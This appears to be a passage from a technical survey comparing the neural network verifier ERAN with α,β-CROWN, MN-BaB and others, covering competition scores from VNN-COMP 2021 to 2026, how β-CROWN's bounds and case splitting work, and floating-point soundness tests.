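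The table shows ERAN's results on the eight scored benchmarks, using the separate overheads. "Refuted" means that ERAN reported a violation of the property.

| Benchmark | Networks | Proved | Refuted | ERAN's score | α,β-CROWN's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verivital | MNIST, with pooling layers | 51 | 7 | 98.4 | 100 |
| marabou-cifar10 | CIFAR10, convolutional | 0 | 52 | 98.1 | 100 |
| mnistfc | MNIST, fully connected | 34 | 22 | 84.7 | 100 |
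| cifar10-resnet | CIFAR10, residual | 43 | 0 | 80.6 | 100 |
| nn4sys | database indexing | 67 | 4 | 80.2 | 100 |
| acasxu | aircraft collision avoidance | 125 | 46 | 78.8 | 90.7 |
| eran | MNIST, ReLU and sigmoid | 46 | 1 | 70.1 | 100 |
| oval21 | CIFAR10, convolutional | 6 | 2 | 52.4 | 89.0 |

Speed contributed a lot to ERAN's two best scores. On verivital, ERAN and VeriNet each proved 51 properties and refuted 7, but VeriNet scored 82.4 because it earned no speed bonuses. ERAN was fastest, or tied for fastest, on 56 of the 58 instances it solved. On marabou-cifar10, nearly all the solved instances were violations. In its incomplete mode, ERAN searched for an adversarial example before attempting a proof, which probably helped it answer these quickly.

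α,β-CROWN solved more instances than ERAN because it proved more properties, 589 compared with 479. Each program refuted 177 instances. These totals cover all nine benchmarks, including cifar2020, which did not count towards the scores. That benchmark reused two networks from 2020 and added a larger one, and it accounts for 41 of α,β-CROWN's 110 additional proofs.

ERAN also fell behind on the benchmark its own team had proposed to compare how well verifiers handle ReLU and sigmoid activations. The benchmark used two normally trained MNIST networks, one with eight hidden layers of 200 ReLUs and one with six hidden layers of 200 sigmoid neurons, and 36 images for each. Although ERAN's developers had tested its refinements on similar networks, it proved 46 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 60 and VeriNet 48. ERAN was not the fastest on any instance.

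On ACAS Xu, ERAN solved 171 of the 186 instances and came seventh. The six programs ahead of it solved between 183 and 185.

ERAN's lowest score came on oval21, where the OVAL team had chosen a separate ε for each image to make every instance difficult. The team searched for the largest ε at which an attack still failed and the smallest ε at which a verifier with single-neuron relaxations could no longer prove robustness. It then took the value two-thirds of the way from the smaller result to the larger. ERAN proved 6 of the 30 instances, half as many as OVAL and α,β-CROWN. Those two programs can keep splitting an instance until their bounds are tight enough, which helps when a fixed relaxation is slightly too loose.

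ERAN's team gave two reasons for its losses. The first was that ERAN used the same set of methods for every instance in a benchmark. When these methods failed, ERAN could stop before the time limit, even though a slower and more precise method might have found a proof.

The second was the hardware. ERAN's LP and MILP solver runs on the CPU, and the machine with the graphics processor had only a sixth as many virtual CPUs as the alternative. According to the team, the CPU held the whole program back. Other teams had the same difficulty, and Bak and colleagues report that several would have liked a machine with both a strong CPU and a strong graphics processor. The organisers offered one from 2022, with 32 virtual CPUs and a graphics processor, but by then ERAN had stopped competing.

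These explanations are plausible, but nobody reran the competition to measure how much either factor affected ERAN's score. The weak CPU cannot fully explain the gap between ERAN and α,β-CROWN, whose team chose the same machine and also used a MILP solver on some benchmarks. ERAN was also the only entrant that the organisers listed as using floating-point-sound arithmetic, which is slower.

### No mismatched results, but a weak test

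The organisers judged none of ERAN's 656 answers incorrect, but they did judge some answers from five other programs incorrect: Marabou (26), Debona (14), NNV (12), NV.jl (5) and Venus (1). Marabou solved 34 instances on verivital but finished with −2,260 points because of its 26 wrong answers there.

A clean record in 2021 is only limited evidence that a verifier is sound, because the organisers did not know the correct answers. They also did not require a program to supply a counterexample when it reported a violation, so they checked answers by comparing the programs with each other. For the published benchmark scores, they treated an answer as wrong only if one program gave it and at least two others all gave the opposite answer. If the programs disagreed in any other way, the organisers ignored the instance. They could not check an answer this way if only one program had given one. Bak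 and colleagues acknowledge that the program in the minority may sometimes have been right.

False proofs are hard to detect this way. As Brix and colleagues point out, a program that always answers "holds" cannot be caught on a benchmark where no one finds a violation. No one found a violation in cifar10-resnet, whose proposers had removed every image whose classification a standard attack could change. Such a program would have received at least 720 points for the 72 instances, more than the 623 that α,β-CROWN earned by solving 58. Agreement between programs is also weaker evidence of correctness when they share methods. Marabou used DeepPoly to compute its bounds, and α,β-CROWN builds on the equivalent method CROWN, so an error common to several programs could go unnoticed.

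The test was therefore weakest for ERAN's 479 proofs. Its 177 refutations are easier to trust because ERAN looks for a concrete input that violates the property.

### The competition after ERAN

In 2022, ETH Zurich entered MN-BaB, the verifier from *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, instead of ERAN. MN-BaB came second among eleven teams, behind α,β-CROWN and ahead of VeriNet. The top two verifiers both combined branch and bound with constraints on several neurons at once. Brix and colleagues, who include ERAN's developer Mark Müller, credit ERAN's 2021 entry with introducing such constraints to the competition.

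From 2022, when two programs disagreed, the organisers penalised the one that reported a violation unless it produced a valid counterexample. They also began giving the same points for violations that were easy to find as for harder ones.

α,β-CROWN has remained in first place. It won for the fourth consecutive time in 2024, according to the University of Illinois' *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, and again in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results from July 2026, when 13 programs competed:

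| Place | Verifier | Organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and others |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Stony Brook University |
| 3 | PyRAT | CEA-List, Université Paris-Saclay |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | George Mason University |
| 5 | NNV | Vanderbilt University |

Neither ERAN nor MN-BaB took part, but several entrants use related methods. PyRAT, like DeepZ, uses abstract interpretation with zonotopes, and it adds branch and bound. Vibecheck combines zonotopes, MILPs and optimized ReLU relaxations with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

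SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program, came ninth. Its result gives some idea of how well bounds like DeepPoly's perform without branch and bound. It first runs an attack, then CROWN, and finally a version of CROWN that optimizes the lower lines of the ReLU relaxations. If all three fail, it stops without an answer.

The competition has also become much larger. The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances, including vision transformers and an image classifier with 138 million parameters. ACAS Xu is still a benchmark, with the same 186 instances and 116-second limit as in 2021. Another benchmark reuses instances from older sets, including oval21 and mnistfc, with the networks rewritten so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify.

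Under the current rules, a verifier loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gets no bonus for speed. The organisers run the network on every reported counterexample to check it. Two benchmarks also test soundness. One encodes logic puzzles, half of them solvable, whose answers are known in advance. The other includes properties with planted counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find, so the organisers can catch a verifier that wrongly reports a proof even if no other program finds the violation.

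## ERAN as a research baseline and its comparison with α,β-CROWN

Researchers still compare new verifiers with ERAN, although it last competed in 2021. Its developers recommend it as a baseline in place of AI2. One reason for its continued use is that the ETH Zurich SRI Lab's repository includes, along with the program, 66 trained MNIST and CIFAR10 networks and the first 100 images of each test set, so other groups can work on the same problems. Many other experiments now use these networks. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) compared eight verifiers on 79 networks, 60 of which came from ERAN.

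ERAN also works with DNNV, a framework for running different verifiers on the same problem. DNNV translates a network and a property into the format each verifier expects, and returns the answer in a standard form. If the verifier supplies a counterexample, DNNV checks it by running the network on it. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the same study, lists ERAN among the supported verifiers.

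Other verifiers have adopted ERAN's methods too. Marabou computes bounds with DeepPoly, and nnenum now has preliminary support for a similar method, according to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

Papers from 2025 and 2026 use different parts of ERAN, which affects how fast it appears to be. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) compares the program Neuton with ERAN's DeepZ and DeepPoly, with a 200-second time limit. On the 17 networks where both programs finished, Neuton computed DeepPoly's bounds a median of 12 times faster than ERAN. But Neuton was usually slower than auto_LiRPA, the library that computes α,β-CROWN's bounds.

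*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses GPUPoly as the baseline instead. The paper's own program, Scepter, was 1.9 to 13.7 times faster than GPUPoly on twelve networks, but GPUPoly was faster than auto_LiRPA on seven of them. The two papers use different networks, but together they suggest that ERAN's speed relative to auto_LiRPA depends a lot on which DeepPoly implementation it uses.

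### How α,β-CROWN works

When DeepPoly's bounds are too loose, ERAN adds constraints and passes the whole problem to a solver. α,β-CROWN starts from CROWN bounds, which are equivalent to DeepPoly's, then adjusts them and splits the problem into cases. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2021) describes the underlying method, β-CROWN. The example from the first section can illustrate it, where x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], a = x₁ + x₂, b = x₁ − x₂, and y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) has the true range [0, 2].

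**Adjusting the slopes (α).** DeepPoly's lower line for a ReLU has slope 0 or 1, but ReLU(x) ≥ αx holds for any α from 0 to 1. Using the same slope for both neurons gives

y ≥ αa + αb = 2αx₁ ≥ −2α.

CROWN's original choice at a tie, α = 1, gives a lower bound of −2. Gradient ascent raises the bound by moving α in small steps towards 0, where the bound reaches the true minimum, 0. In a larger network, the program adjusts the slopes of all undecided neurons together to improve the final bound, whereas DeepPoly chooses each slope only to minimise the area of that neuron's relaxation.

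**Splitting into cases.** The upper bound of 3 comes from the upper lines, so α cannot improve it. To prove y < 2.5, α,β-CROWN has to split. Suppose it starts with b:

- If b < 0, then ReLU(b) = 0 and y ≤ 0.5a + 1 ≤ 2, which is enough.
- If b ≥ 0, then ReLU(b) = b and y ≤ 0.5a + 1 + b = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1, which can still reach 3.

The second case needs another split, on a. If a < 0, then y = b ≤ 2. If a ≥ 0, then y = a + b = 2x₁ ≤ 2. So y is below 2.5 in every case, and the property holds. PRIMA reaches the same bound without splitting, because its joint constraint gives y ≤ x₁ + 1.

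**Enforcing the cases (β).** When a and b are both at least 0, y cannot be negative. But the formula y = 2x₁ only gives y ≥ −2 on the whole input square, because it includes points outside this case. α,β-CROWN corrects for this by subtracting β₁a + β₂b, where β₁ and β₂ are at least 0. This amount is never negative within the case, so subtracting it leaves a valid lower bound:

y ≥ (1 − β₁)a + (1 − β₂)b.

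Setting β₁ = β₂ = 1 gives y ≥ 0. Gradient ascent finds suitable values of α and β together. If the conditions of a case contradict each other, the bound can grow without limit, which shows that the case is empty. Without β, CROWN would need a slow LP solver to detect such cases.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed neuron ranges, the best α and β give the same bound as an LP with the same splits. Any α from 0 to 1 and any β ≥ 0 give a valid bound, so the program doesn't have to find the best values. It can also tighten the neuron ranges as it goes, and may then get a tighter bound than an LP that uses fixed ranges.

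These calculations consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can bound many cases at once. ERAN's solver uses tighter constraints, but it runs on the CPU and is hard to move to a graphics processor. By 2026, adjustable slopes and ReLU splitting had become the usual approach among leading verifiers, according to *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026).

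### β-CROWN against PRIMA

On the 300 CIFAR10 problems from 2020, β-CROWN left 5 unsolved under the same one-hour limit, compared with ERAN's 14. It averaged 118, 78 and 6 seconds on the three networks, far less than ERAN, but it ran on a different machine and had another year of development.

Wang and colleagues also compared PRIMA with a version of β-CROWN that stopped its branch and bound early. The table shows the share of images that each method verified on some of the networks, with average times in brackets. The ceiling is again the share that attacks failed to rule out.

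| Network | Images | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 1,000 | 51.0% (159 s) | 69.9% (102 s) | 84.2% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 1,000 | 59.8% (42 s) | 72.7% (7 s) | 73.2% |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig | 1,000 | 48.3% (176 s) | 51.6% (15 s) | 55.0% |
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 200 | 44.5% (136 s) | 70.5% (21 s) | 76.5% |
| CIFAR10 CNN-A-Mix | 200 | 37.5% (34 s) | 41.5% (50 s) | 53.0% |
| CIFAR10 CNN-B-Adv | 200 | 38.0% (344 s) | 46.5% (32 s) | 65.0% |

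β-CROWN verified more images on 15 of the 16 networks in the full comparison and tied on the other. For the tests with 200 images, PRIMA had one graphics processor and 20 CPUs, while β-CROWN had one of each, so a shortage of CPUs doesn't explain the gap. On 6×100 and the other fully connected networks, β-CROWN spent 80% of its time budget narrowing neuron ranges with MILPs before it started splitting. Its lead there thus came partly from a technique that ERAN also uses.

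ERAN's repository gives different PRIMA results for two of these networks. PRIMA verified 50 of 100 images on CNN-A-Mix, at about 21 seconds each, and 43 of 100 on CNN-B-Adv, at about 260 seconds each. The final MILP in the second test had a 500-second limit. The networks classified all of these images correctly, whereas Wang and colleagues' 200 images included some they misclassified, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

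The share of potentially robust images that each verifier proved robust allows a rough comparison. In ERAN's tests, at most 69 images could be robust on CNN-A-Mix and 83 on CNN-B-Adv, and PRIMA proved 72% and 52% of these. In Wang and colleagues' tests, PRIMA proved 71% and 58%, and β-CROWN proved 78% and 72%. β-CROWN's advantage was therefore modest on CNN-A-Mix but larger on CNN-B-Adv.

### MN-BaB: joint constraints with branch and bound

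MN-BaB, the verifier that ETH Zurich entered in 2022, combines the two approaches. It uses adjustable slopes and splitting like α,β-CROWN, but it also includes PRIMA's joint constraints, each with a multiplier γ ≥ 0. In the example, with p = ReLU(a) and q = ReLU(b), the joint constraint is p + q ≤ 1 + (a + b)/2. The right-hand side minus the left is never negative, so adding γ times this difference to y = p + q gives a valid upper bound:

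y ≤ (1 − γ)(p + q) + γ(1 + (a + b)/2).

For γ between 0 and 1, substituting the upper lines for p and q gives y ≤ x₁ + 2 − γ, which is at most 3 − γ. Increasing γ from 0 to 1 lowers the bound from DeepPoly's 3 to the true maximum, 2. MN-BaB adjusts such multipliers on a graphics processor, without an LP solver. It also uses them to choose splits, favouring neurons whose joint constraints strongly affect the bound and splits that need little computation.

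*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* tests these parts separately on ResNet6-A, a residual CIFAR10 network, using 100 images of which at most 75 could be robust. The basic bounds verified 30 images, and adding joint constraints raised this to 39. Splitting alone verified 42, and splitting with joint constraints verified 47. Adding the new rules for choosing splits raised this to 55. Joint constraints reduced the number of cases by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

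The paper also compares MN-BaB with ERAN and β-CROWN. ERAN combined PRIMA with a MILP for part or all of the network. The MN-BaB column shows the better of two configurations.

| Network | ERAN | β-CROWN | MN-BaB | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall | 73.2% (38 s) | 71.6% (46 s) | 71.0% (21 s) | 73.2% |
| MNIST ConvBig | 78.6% (6 s) | 77.7% (78 s) | 78.3% (21 s) | 78.6% |
| CIFAR10 ConvSmall | 47.2% (54 s) | 46.3% (18 s) | 46.1% (16 s) | 48.1% |
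| CIFAR10 ConvBig | 48.2% (128 s) | 50.3% (55 s) | 51.5% (37 s) | 55.0% |
| CIFAR10 ResNet6-A | 45% (115 s) | 52% (263 s) | 55% (171 s) | 75% |
| CIFAR10 ResNet8-A | 11% (363 s) | 18% (497 s) | 23% (371 s) | 70% |

ERAN verified the most images on the first three networks, where the MILP was still manageable, and settled every image on two of them. It fell behind on the harder networks, where the MILP no longer scales. β-CROWN's first four results came from Wang and colleagues' own tests, so those times are not directly comparable with MN-BaB's, which were measured on one RTX 2080 Ti GPU with 16 CPU cores.

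β-CROWN's results also differ between papers. The October 2021 version of Wang and colleagues' paper gives 79.3% on MNIST ConvBig, or 793 of 1,000 images, although the ceiling in the table above allows only 786. Both figures cannot be right for the same network and inputs. Different image preprocessing could explain the conflict, as could a numerical error. Wang and colleagues mention a difference in input normalization for another network, the CIFAR10 ResNet.

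Researchers still study joint constraints, for example in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026). α,β-CROWN has moved closer to ERAN's approach. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it now tightens its bounds with cutting planes (additional constraints that can involve several neurons) and uses MILPs on smaller networks.

### An independent study without ERAN

König and colleagues tested five verifiers that run on CPUs (BaBSB, Marabou, Neurify, nnenum and VeriNet) and three that use GPUs (α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and BaDNB, which is part of the OVAL framework). ERAN met their criteria, but they left it out because they considered it superseded by MN-BaB. That reason is only partly convincing, since ERAN had verified more images than MN-BaB on three of the networks above.

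The researchers used the default settings and a limit of one hour per problem. Each CPU verifier had a single core, and the others had a GTX 1080 Ti graphics processor. With ε = 0.012, the results on ReLU networks were:

| Verifier | MNIST problems solved | CIFAR10 problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 of 2,500 | 1,828 of 2,500 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 of 2,500 | 1,639 of 2,500 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 of 2,500 | 2,332 of 2,500 |

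The study's main finding is that verifiers complement each other. BaDNB solved 250 CIFAR10 problems that neither of the other two solved. Among the CPU verifiers, Neurify solved 915 CIFAR10 problems and VeriNet 841, but running both for half an hour each solved 963.

The CIFAR10 results provide little evidence of how well the verifiers prove robustness, though. Of the 2,364 problems that at least one of the three solved, 2,262 were violations, so BaDNB's lead mostly reflects how well it finds counterexamples.

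### Floating-point soundness

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding errors can invalidate verifiers' guarantees. This can happen even if the verifier guards against errors in its own calculations, because the network's outputs may differ slightly from those that exact arithmetic would give.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that ERAN's developers claim floating-point soundness for everything except its external solver, while α,β-CROWN, Marabou and most other verifiers assume exact arithmetic throughout.

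In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested ERAN on networks they had built with hidden backdoors, which change the classification depending on the numerical precision or the order in which the computer adds numbers. They also included an older attack that exploits errors in a verifier's optimization solver. A verifier passed if it proved none of the first 100 MNIST images robust.

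| Verifier | Precision | Order, easy | Order, medium | Order, hard | Solver errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepZ and DeepPoly | failed | passed | passed | failed | passed |
| RefinePoly (DeepPoly with a solver) | failed | passed | passed | failed | failed |
| RefineZono | failed | passed | passed | failed | solver error |
| β-CROWN, 64-bit | failed | passed | failed | failed | passed |
| MN-BaB | failed | passed | failed | failed | failed |

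The last column fits ERAN's stated exception, because DeepPoly passed on its own but failed when combined with the solver. ERAN's analyses also did better than β-CROWN and MN-BaB on the medium test. Szász and colleagues attribute this to wider intervals or a lucky order of operations. They also show that none of the methods guarantees correct results for every deployed network.

These failures involve networks designed by an attacker, and none of the eight software and hardware set-ups in the study triggered the hardest backdoor. Rounding seems less dangerous in ordinary networks. Murray tested a different kind of verifier, which assumes exact arithmetic, on three normally trained networks. An attack found false proofs only for specially constructed inputs with an ε of about two millionths or less, and found none for test images at the usual values of ε.

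Accounting for rounding can be expensive. Some graphics processors perform double-precision arithmetic up to 64 times more slowly than single-precision arithmetic. Single precision is faster, but its larger rounding errors can make sound bounds useless. Murray ran GPUPoly in both modes on an A10 graphics processor and measured the share of test images that the network classified correctly and GPUPoly proved robust:

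| Network | Double precision | Single precision |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.1% | 90.5% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.4% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR10 | 41.3% | 0.02% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.5% | 0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.5% | 0% |

The double-precision results apply only to networks run in double precision, but these networks normally run in single precision. GPUPoly adds an allowance for rounding to each product in its analysis, and the allowances build up through the layers. Murray's method adds a single allowance to the final comparison between classes. In single precision, it kept at least 98% of its proofs on four networks and 77% on CIFAR10. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop CPU, compared with 104 to 631 milliseconds for GPUPoly in double precision.

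### What a fair comparison must state

A result labelled only "ERAN" is hard to interpret. For the ConvSmall network on the same 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.12, ERAN verified about 16% with DeepPoly and 73% with PRIMA and a MILP. Anyone comparing results therefore has to name the domain and any refinements, as well as the numerical precision for GPUPoly.

The version also matters, since PRIMA's published results for this network differ between versions of the paper. Wang and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in their 200-image tests by naming the exact code version, from June 2021.

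ERAN's refined analyses stop the solver after a fixed time, by default one second per LP or MILP, so the same command can verify fewer images on a slower processor. A paper should therefore state the time limits per solver call and per image, and list the CPU cores as well as the graphics processor.
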